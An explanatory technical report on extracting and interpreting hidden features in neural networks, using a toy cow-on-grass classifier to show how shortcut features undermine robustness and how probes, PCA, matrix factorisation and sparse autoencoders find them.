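# Finding the hidden features that drive a neural network's predictions, as a check on robustness during development

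## What is a hidden feature, and what is robustness?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label. In between, it computes thousands of intermediate quantities that no programmer chose. Some of these vary with a property a person would recognise, such as an edge at a certain angle or a stretch of green, and researchers call them hidden features. They matter to developers because a network can get the right answers using features that stop working when conditions change. A developer who finds such a feature before release can test for the failure or retrain the model.

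### From layers to features

Most networks are chains of layers. The first layer turns the input x into a list of numbers. Each later layer does the same with the list it receives, until the last one produces scores for the possible answers. Each unit in a layer is called a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer form its activation vector, written h(x). In a common design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This replacement step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, each score would just be a weighted sum of the input numbers, however many layers the network had.

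A very small network of this kind appears in LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. It has one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) · Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

Neuron j has a pattern of weights wⱼ, and its activation is large when the input lines up with that pattern. The number aⱼ sets how strongly and in which direction that activation moves the output f(x). The sign of f(x) determines which of the two classes the network predicts.

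A hidden feature is a function of h(x) that varies with some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. The next simplest is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons treated as one feature, which is useful when several neurons together track a property. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a study of neural networks for aircraft, writes an intermediate value as a function from inputs to real numbers. The definition of a hidden feature adds little to this. The value exists for every input, even if nobody has a name for the property it tracks.

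A feature is *encoded* if an observer can read it from the activations, and *used* if changing it changes the output. For example, a network's activations might distinguish morning from afternoon in every photograph without that information affecting the label. In its review of earlier work, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that networks still learn the features a task is about even when their predictions favour other cues, and that a little further training on data without those cues shifts reliance back to the task's features. We would expect this if those features had been encoded all along but hardly used. Finding a sensible feature inside a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the predictions rely on it.

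Moayeri and colleagues also formally define core and spurious features. They split the properties of the input into a core set C and a spurious set S, such that once C is fixed, S carries no further information about the label. A spurious feature can still predict the label very well, because it can occur together with a core one. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so grass predicts "cow", but it adds nothing once the animal's shape is known. Which features are core depends on the task, and grass would be core for a program that classifies landscapes.

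### A cow classifier driven by grass

Suppose a network has boiled each photograph down to two hidden features. Shape, s, is 1 if the animal has the shape of a cow and 0 if it does not. Grass, g, is 1 if there is grass in the picture and 0 otherwise. Whether the animal is a cow depends on s alone. The last layer computes

score = s + 2g − 1.5

and the answer is "cow" when the score is positive. Half of the development images show cows, and s and g agree in 95% of them.

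| Picture | s | g | Score | Answer | Share in development | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | cow (right) | 47.5% | 25% |
| Cow off grass | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | not cow (wrong) | 2.5% | 25% |
| Other animal on grass | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | cow (wrong) | 2.5% | 25% |
| Other animal off grass | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | not cow (right) | 47.5% | 25% |

The classifier's answer matches the grass column in every row, so it is wrong exactly when shape and grass disagree. Its accuracy in development is 95%. In a region where many cows stand in barns and sheep have the pasture, shape and grass agree only half the time. Accuracy there falls to 50%, which is chance level, because the mix of pictures has changed while the weights have stayed the same.

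The classifier encodes shape, which moves the score by a full point but never far enough to change the label. So the classifier uses shape only if "the output" means the score rather than the label. Ablation tests a feature by setting it to a fixed value to see what changes, so anyone running it has to decide first which output to measure.

### Robust to what?

Saying that the cow classifier is not robust is incomplete without naming the change it is not robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain (the range of changes that count) and a tolerance. The target is robust if no change of the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes this up as a unified analysis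 of the concept. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a survey of testing software, defines robustness in similar but more practical terms, as reliable predictive performance under specified changes in the input, within an acceptable tolerance.

For the cow classifier, let the target be accuracy and the modifier be the rate at which shape and grass agree. Accuracy then equals the agreement rate, so with a tolerance of five percentage points, the classifier is robust only while agreement stays at 90% or above. If the modifier is instead the share of pictures that show cows, the classifier stays robust however rare cows become, because accuracy remains at 95% as long as shape and grass still agree in 95% of the pictures of each class.

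The changes that researchers study fall roughly into four kinds.

*Adversarial perturbations* are small changes computed to make a model fail. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of noise, invisible to people, that makes a medical classifier label a mole malignant with high confidence.

*Natural corruptions* are unintentional changes to an input. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large image models, lists blur, noise and pixelation from damaged sensors as examples.

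*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. Hornischer gives the example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many. Such a shift can greatly reduce accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues cite a 40–45% drop in accuracy when object detectors trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are tested on pictures of household objects taken from unusual angles.

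*Weak performance on subgroups* can occur without any new data. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training photographs pair water birds with water and land birds with land. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes models as doing poorly on birds with the other background. The cow classifier already had zero accuracy on cows off grass during development, but the data contained so few of these pictures that overall accuracy was still 95%. Accuracy collapsed later because these pictures made up a larger share of the data.

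Authors define these categories differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, groups corruptions and distribution shift together as "natural robustness". The survey of image models separates them, but counts weather, lighting and degraded image quality as distribution shift. In a field study in Thailand, a screening model for diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists during its development could not grade many of the images because clinics took them in poor light. Freiesleben and Grote classify this as distribution shift, but it could equally be classed as a corruption. The label matters little as long as the developer says which images changed and how.

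Improving one kind of robustness can reduce another. The usual defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, in which developers add such perturbations to the training examples. Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds. They explain this with a simple linear model. If the total change an attacker can make is limited and the model uses only core features, the attacker can put all of the change into those features. If the model also uses spurious features, the attacker has to divide the change among more features, so using them makes the model harder to attack. If the limit applies only to the largest change in any one feature, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, and the effect appears only if the spurious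 features are larger in scale than the core ones. Wang and colleagues found that training with perturbations of this second type can instead make classifiers less dependent on a spurious feature, in their case on synthetic data with a moderate spurious correlation. Testing a model against attacks therefore cannot replace testing it under distribution shift.

### Why a good test score proves so little

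Developers normally shuffle their data and hold part of it back as a test set. The model never trains on those images, so success on them rules out mere memorisation. But they come from the same farms, cameras and seasons as the training images. According to Freiesleben and Grote, the test error estimates the error to expect on data distributed like the data observed so far.

The cow classifier gets about 50 of 1,000 held-out pictures wrong. A second classifier, which uses only shape and misreads 5% of shapes at random, perhaps because of an odd pose, also gets about 50 wrong. The two have the same accuracy on the test set, but in the region with the barns the first falls to 50% while the second stays at 95%. Collecting 100,000 more pictures from the same farms would give a more precise estimate of the 95% accuracy, but that figure still would not distinguish the two classifiers.

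Mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Cima and colleagues set out a classical bound from statistical learning theory: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's error on its sample and its error on unseen data is at most

√[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the class of models is. With enough data the gap becomes small. The symbols describe the sample and the class of models, though, and the bound assumes that the unseen data come from the same distribution. It does not cover the barns.

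A developer could split the test results by group and see that all the errors are cows off grass or other animals on it, but only if someone had thought of grass and labelled it. And if shape and grass had agreed in every picture instead of 95% of them, there would be no errors to split. Freiesleben and Grote note that shortcuts may go unnoticed until deployment because outside data for a check may not exist, a pressing problem with rare or new diseases. Inspecting the network itself does not depend on such data in the same way, because the developer can find the weight of 2 on grass without having any pictures of a cow indoors.

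### Why training produces shortcuts

The bad weights in the toy example were assumed. Since s predicts the label perfectly, a classifier could ignore grass without losing accuracy, so one may wonder why training would ever produce those weights.

Part of the answer is that real features are noisy, and with noisy features a spurious cue really does help on the training data. Wang and colleagues work with a version of the cow problem in which both features are blurred, the spurious one agrees with the label in 95% of the training data, and the test data are balanced. For the best linear classifier on the training data, the accuracy within a group is

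Φ[(m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)]

with a plus where the two features agree and a minus where they disagree. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m₁ and m₂ measure how cleanly the core and the spurious feature can be told apart from their opposites, and τ is the relative weight on the spurious one. Take a blurry shape feature that is right 84% of the time when used alone (m₁ = 1) and a crisp grass feature that detects grass correctly 98% of the time (m₂ = 4). A classifier that weights them equally (τ = 1) reaches 94% on the training distribution, ten points better than shape alone. On balanced data it gets 54%, and shape alone still gets 84%. A developer who selects models by development accuracy would pick the worse one for the new region every time.

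The other part of the answer is speed. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to each weight would reduce the error on them, and makes that change. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved what SGD does in a case where the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut.

The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label is one class if the first two entries differ and the other if they are equal, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). Neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the shortcut, since it agrees with the label in nearly all examples, and the remaining entries are noise. Earlier work had shown that a network of this type can learn XOR when there is no shortcut, and how much data that takes.

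At first, the weights on the shortcut and the weights on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a far larger head start because training can immediately use a single entry that matches the label. Soon the sign of the network's output is just the sign of the third entry. The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, gives little weight to examples the network already gets right by a wide margin. With a nearly perfect shortcut, that is almost all of them. As the shortcut grows, the pressure to learn anything else weakens, and the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on those where it disagrees, even with an amount of data that would have been enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

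The theorem covers only shortcuts so reliable that the share of disagreeing examples shrinks towards zero as the strings grow. In simulations with a larger, constant share and strings of length 100, errors on the disagreeing examples eventually pushed the shortcut weights back down, and after about 500 steps several neurons picked up the XOR pattern. The network still kept the shortcut, with one set of neurons for XOR and another for the shortcut. The evidence for this behaviour consists of simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron, all for a network with one hidden layer, which is far simpler than a modern image classifier.

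*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a different simplified model, that training learns the spurious feature faster at first if that feature is frequent enough and stronger than the core one. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing for the study of training dynamics, describes evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and more complex patterns only later. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. XOR fits this order because the shortcut shows in the averages, while the true rule shows only in a product of two entries. The essay also suggests that training may instead favour very frequent patterns, which happen to be simple because of nature or the way we collect data.

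Simplicity bias is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports experiments on pictures of handwritten digits with one pixel added as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD gave better results than Muon, a newer training procedure with less of this bias, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. How much a developer should worry about grass thus depends on whether grass is easier to learn than a cow. It probably is, since cows appear in many poses and the grass is usually green. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a remedy for simplicity bias but reports no known generic solution.

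### Development time

The time to look for such features is after training and before release, a stage this report calls development time. Developers can then inspect the weights and the training data, and nobody depends on the model yet. They can run the model on a million pictures, change an activation and see how the output responds, look at the photographs that made a neuron respond, and retrain the model if the result is bad.

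Explanations for users during operation differ from those for engineers during development. A farmer with a camera in the yard might see the decisive pixels highlighted, notice that they are all grass, and overrule the answer. That helps with one photograph but does not show how many of last month's answers also relied on grass. Cima and colleagues sort explanations by who receives them and by how much time and expertise that person has. A pilot in flight, for example, has much less time than an engineer or an accident investigator. The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly distinguishes engineers and authorities, who need enough insight to detect leftover bias and unintended behaviour, from end users, who need something clear and timely and may have no use for an explanation in an emergency. EASA has since followed this guidance on machine learning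 with a proposal for formal specifications.

At this stage, a developer does not have the data the model will be used on. The developer can learn from the weights that grass drives the model's answers, but only someone who knows farms can judge whether grass and cows will appear together on the next one.

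## How are hidden features extracted from a trained network?

To check whether the cow classifier depends on grass, a developer first has to find what represents grass inside the network. They run a set of pictures through the network and record one layer's activations in a table, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. A candidate feature is either a single column or a direction, which is a weighted combination of several columns. The developer can get the weights from labelled examples or from an algorithm that looks for patterns in the table without labels.

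### Single neurons

A neuron's column of activations can be used as is, unless the same neuron appears at every position in the picture, as it does in most image networks. Developers then usually take its average or maximum over all positions to get one number per picture. The network also processes neurons individually, which is a reason to prefer them to arbitrary directions. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and each unit in the next layer has its own weight for it.

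The toy cow classifier keeps shape in one neuron and grass in another, so its developer could stop here. Real networks rarely look this tidy. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. If a prediction depends on such a neuron, the developer still does not know which of those things matters. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to directions instead.

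### Directions from labelled examples

Suppose the developer wants the direction that stands for the shape of a cow. They label some pictures +1 (cow) or −1 (no cow) and fit a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that sees only the activation vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + τ‖w‖²

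Here hᵢ is the activation vector of picture i and yᵢ is its label. The first term is small when the score w · hᵢ + b has the correct sign and is far from zero. The second term penalises large weights, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. After fitting, w is the direction, and w · h is its activation on a new picture with activation vector h.

A concept activation vector is also a direction in the network's activation space. To find it, the developer collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations, and takes the vector at right angles to the boundary. A related score, TCAV, measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to changes along that vector. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation vector of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures.

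Any direction that separates the two sets of pictures lowers the loss, whether or not it represents a cow's shape, so w also reflects other differences between the sets. If most of the cow pictures contain grass, the "shape" direction will be partly a grass direction. The developer may then report that the classifier relies on shape, when both the classifier and the probe rely at least partly on grass.

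The penalty on large weights can make this worse. Suppose the layer stores shape as +1 or −1 and grass as +5 or −5. To move the score by one point, the probe needs a weight of 1 on shape but only 0.2 on grass. Since the penalty squares the weights, shape costs 1 and grass costs 0.04. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this holds in general. They rewrite the penalty as

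τ · Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations along the k-th of a set of uncorrelated directions, and vₖ is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. If a spurious feature has a large variance, the probe leans on it, and if there are enough neurons the probe can fit the exceptions by memorising noise.

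Their remedy is to whiten the activations before fitting. The developer subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto uncorrelated directions and divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation, so that the fit doesn't favor directions with larger variance. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the resulting weights in a simple model with many noise features. When the spurious feature has five times the scale of the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the formula gives a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one. Even with its larger scale, the spurious feature moves the score by only 0.02.

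They also tested whitening on real networks. For Waterbirds, they fitted a probe for the type of bird to the last-layer activations of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Whitening raised accuracy in the worst group (the combination of bird and background with the highest error rate) by 13.5 percentage points, without using background labels. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation leaves the neurons correlated, and whitening beat that procedure by 23.6 points.

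Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The spurious cue there is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this cue may not have a large variance, and that the task may actually require it. The method works only when the unwanted feature is the one with the large variance. Whitening also inflates directions that hardly vary, so they use an adjusted estimate of the variances, which matters for a developer with a few dozen concept pictures and thousands of neurons. If every cow picture contains grass and no other picture does, no preprocessing can tell the two features apart, and the developer has to find pictures of cows without grass, such as a cow in a barn.

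### Directions found without labels

A probe can find only features that someone has chosen to label. Other methods search the table of activations for patterns, which researchers name afterward.

The oldest method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that one, and so on. It is quick and gives a unique answer unless two variances are equal, but it handles shortcuts badly. In the cow classifier, where shape and grass nearly always agree, the first principal component is their sum, which accounts for 95% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which accounts for 5%. A developer who keeps only the first gets a "cow on grass" feature and discards the direction that distinguishes cows in barns from sheep in pastures.

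Matrix factorisation drops the requirement of right angles. If A is the table of activations, and none of them is negative (as after a ReLU), an algorithm looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a direction, and each row of U lists how much of each direction one picture contains. Because the amounts can't cancel each other out, the directions tend to correspond to parts of a picture.

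CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorisation) applies this to image classifiers. The developer takes the pictures that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into smaller crops, runs each crop through the network and factorises the resulting activations. Cropping helps find shortcuts because it can separate features that always occur together in whole pictures. For example, a corner of a cow photograph often shows grass and no cow. If a direction still seems to mix several things, the developer can take the crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which is the recursive step. However, the developer has to choose the number of directions in advance, and each run covers only one class.

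### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

PCA returns no more directions than a layer has neurons, and CRAFT normally returns far fewer. Many researchers came to think that a layer uses more features than it has neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, the layer stores them by letting their directions overlap.

A layer of two units can illustrate this, if the units have no ReLU and can take negative values. It stores three features at equal angles:

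| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Barn | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both units are polysemantic. The second, for example, goes up for grass and down for barns. The next layer can still recover a feature that occurs alone. A picture with only grass, at strength 2, has the activation vector (−1, 1.73). For each feature, the next layer multiplies each number in this vector by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 2 for grass and −1 for the other two features, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. But if shape and grass occur together at strength 1, the result for each is only 0.5. The features interfere with each other, so the scheme works well only when few of them are present at once.

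Layers with thousands of units have room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so any two interfere little. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an account for lay readers, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network stored more than 30 of them, in overlapping directions.

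If real networks do this, the developer needs a method that can find more directions than there are neurons and that assumes only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that does this. It learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each SAE feature is:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

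Its decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the directions, each with length 1, and the b terms are constants that training also sets. The SAE trains on millions of activation vectors, while the original network stays fixed, to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the table and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with all constants at zero. A picture with shape at strength 2 has h = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is zero. But f = (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so the first has the lower loss.

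Adding grass at strength 1 gives h = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder returns f = (1.5, 0, 0), which gives grass a strength of 0 and leaves a squared error of 0.75. The dictionary can reconstruct h exactly with f = (2, 1, 0), but the encoder misses this solution because it computes only one weighted sum per feature. A developer looking for grass in this picture would wrongly conclude that the layer does not encode it.

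A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, k, on the number of active features, which the developer sets directly. It keeps the k largest values the encoder computes, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Because the penalty grows with the size of the activations, it also pushes down the activations of features that are present, a side effect that TopK avoids.

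### What the developer has to choose

None of these settings has a correct value, and each affects which features the developer sees.

A developer looking for shortcuts in an image classifier usually extracts features from one or more middle layers. Early layers mostly represent edges and textures, and may not yet represent a cow. Close to the output, the cow's shape and the grass around it may already have merged into a single quantity that represents "cow".

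The dictionary size is usually a multiple of the length of the activation vector. If the dictionary is too small, different features have to share a direction. If it is too large, one feature splits into many, as when grass becomes tall grass, mown grass and grass in shadow, and each may look unimportant when tested alone.

*Sparsity.* A high λ or a low k gives short lists of features that are easy to read but leave out weak features. With a very low λ or a very high k, almost any combination of directions can reconstruct the activations, and the features lose their meaning.

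An SAE learns directions that are useful on its own training data, so it may combine two features that usually occur together. Suppose an SAE is trained on the cow classifier's shape and grass features. Training penalizes total activity, which is 2 units for a cow on grass if each feature has its own direction. Adding a third direction halfway between them, "cow on grass", reduces this to 1.41. The average over all the development pictures falls from 1.00 to 0.72, so training favors adding the third direction. The SAE's separate shape and grass features are then both zero on the 95% of cow pictures that show grass. A developer who ablates the grass feature will see no change on those pictures and may wrongly conclude that grass does not matter.

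Researchers call this absorption, because a specific feature has taken over cases that belong to a more general one. Unlike more pictures from the same farms, pictures of barns and empty fields would help, because the combined direction would then save less.

### The dispute over the right unit

In 2026, several groups argued that the move away from neurons was a mistake. Most of their evidence comes from transformer language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Its neurons are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

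In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked units (neurons or SAE features) by how much each contributed to the gap between the two verbs, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. They then tested whether the kept units could reproduce the gap, and whether ablating only those units would destroy it. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is close to the number of SAE features required.

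Arora and colleagues say earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP block, after it mixes its neurons together. The task took about 100 times as many units when measured there. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a less noisy way of ranking units.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to read back out. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata called this a misreading, because no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also now believes that the neuron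 for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

Researchers could interpret hardly any neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had a neuron for each kind of car. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

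Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and the definition of "one job" each account for some of the difference. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew. Cammarata also acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

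A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Tigges and colleagues first listed three results that would have counted against neurons as interpretable units: that neurons rarely have an identifiable role, that no short description covers the inputs on which they fire strongly, or that descriptions cannot predict when they fire. They looked for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others. Given only a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some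 genuinely polysemantic neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic only if its output is ignored. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

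A developer worried about shortcuts needs to know what makes a neuron fire as well as what it adds to the output. A neuron that always adds "cow" to the output is easy to describe, but it may be firing because of the grass.

Critics have questioned both the measurements and the conclusions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the 2.9% limit from Tigges and colleagues. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire test had also left one always-active expert untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 8% to about 18%.

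These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because those neurons account for one choice between two verbs, while inneratom-ai counted what a model needs to predict text in general. A developer who asks why a classifier confuses sheep with cows is also asking a narrow question, which is a reason to use neurons. The larger figures matter to anyone who hopes to interpret a whole model.

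The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is compatible with individual neurons having clear labels, because knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

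Both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, an SAE is reasonable for the residual stream but unnecessary for the neurons. Polysemantic neurons would not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Such a layer has no more features than neurons, so a dictionary larger than the layer would be a mistake.

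Most methods that use directions assume that a direction represents one feature and that a larger activation means more of it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated one. These vectors could be considered artificial, since Hewitt optimised them for the purpose. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural, and that there is no more reason to call vectors from SAEs natural. The experiments show that such directions exist, but not how often a probe or an SAE would find one.

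Some of this can be tested directly. Finding a second circuit in which later neurons read a feature spread over unrelated neurons would count against Cammarata's view, and Cammarata knows of no published example. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate. Arora and colleagues want researchers to compare every new SAE method with neurons, which recent work on circuits had not done. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

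### What each kind of unit costs and can miss

Using a network's neurons as features requires no further training or labels, but researchers must then find and interpret the relevant ones. To explain how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 relevant neurons and selected 23 of them by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually recognise harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A test that discards weak activations because the average loss hardly changes could also discard a shortcut that matters in only 2% of pictures.

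Most of the effort in using a probe goes into assembling good examples, in which the pictures with and without the concept differ in little else. This takes much less effort for grass than for a subtle sign of disease. A probe also can't find a cue that nobody suspected, and a successful probe shows only that the network encodes a feature. PCA and CRAFT need neither labels nor a second network to train, so they are sensible methods to try first, but they find only a few directions, and a rare feature may be too small to appear among them.

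SAEs need the most computing resources. The ones that Arora and colleagues used for comparison have eight features for every number in the residual stream, which for Llama 3.1 8B means about 268 million weights per layer. A set covering the residual stream at all 32 layers would have more weights than the model itself. Even then, the SAEs' reconstructions leave out part of each activation vector. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. SAEs have changed since then, but the part they leave out is still unlabelled and could contain a shortcut. The developer of the cow classifier can check by running the network with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. If its errors on cows in barns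 disappear, the SAE has left out something that helped to cause them.

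## How does a developer learn what a feature responds to?

Extraction gives the developer numbered neurons or directions without names. The cow classifier's grass neuron, for example, might be identified only as number 212 in its layer. To name it, the developer looks at real or synthetic pictures that activate it, or has another model describe those pictures.

### The pictures that activate it most

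Developers usually start by running a dataset through the network, sorting the pictures by the feature's activation and looking at the top few. This needs no further training and works equally well for neurons, probe directions and SAE features.

Labelling a feature by looking at pictures that activate it works badly when two properties occur together, as they do with a shortcut. The toy grass neuron is equally active on every picture with grass, and 95% of those pictures in the development data also show a cow. If the developer draws nine of them at random, there is a 63% chance that all nine show a cow. The developer would then probably label the neuron "cow" and mistake the shortcut for the core feature.

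The top nine pictures also don't show what activates a neuron more weakly. A neuron might respond fully to pasture and at half strength to football pitches and green carpets. The pitches and carpets would be missing from the top nine, even though the neuron's response to them also affects the score.

The choice of published examples can also mislead readers. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and an article has room for only a handful. If these are the clearest ones, readers will overestimate how easy the rest are to name. Choosing neurons at random avoids this.

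### Pictures made to activate it

The alternative is to construct a picture that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, a procedure known as activation maximisation. The developer starts from random noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, makes those changes and repeats. The aim is to find

x* = argmaxₓ [hₖ(x) − λR(x)]

where hₖ(x) is the activation of neuron k on picture x. The regulariser R(x) is large for pictures that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets how much that counts. Without it, the result is often high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing.

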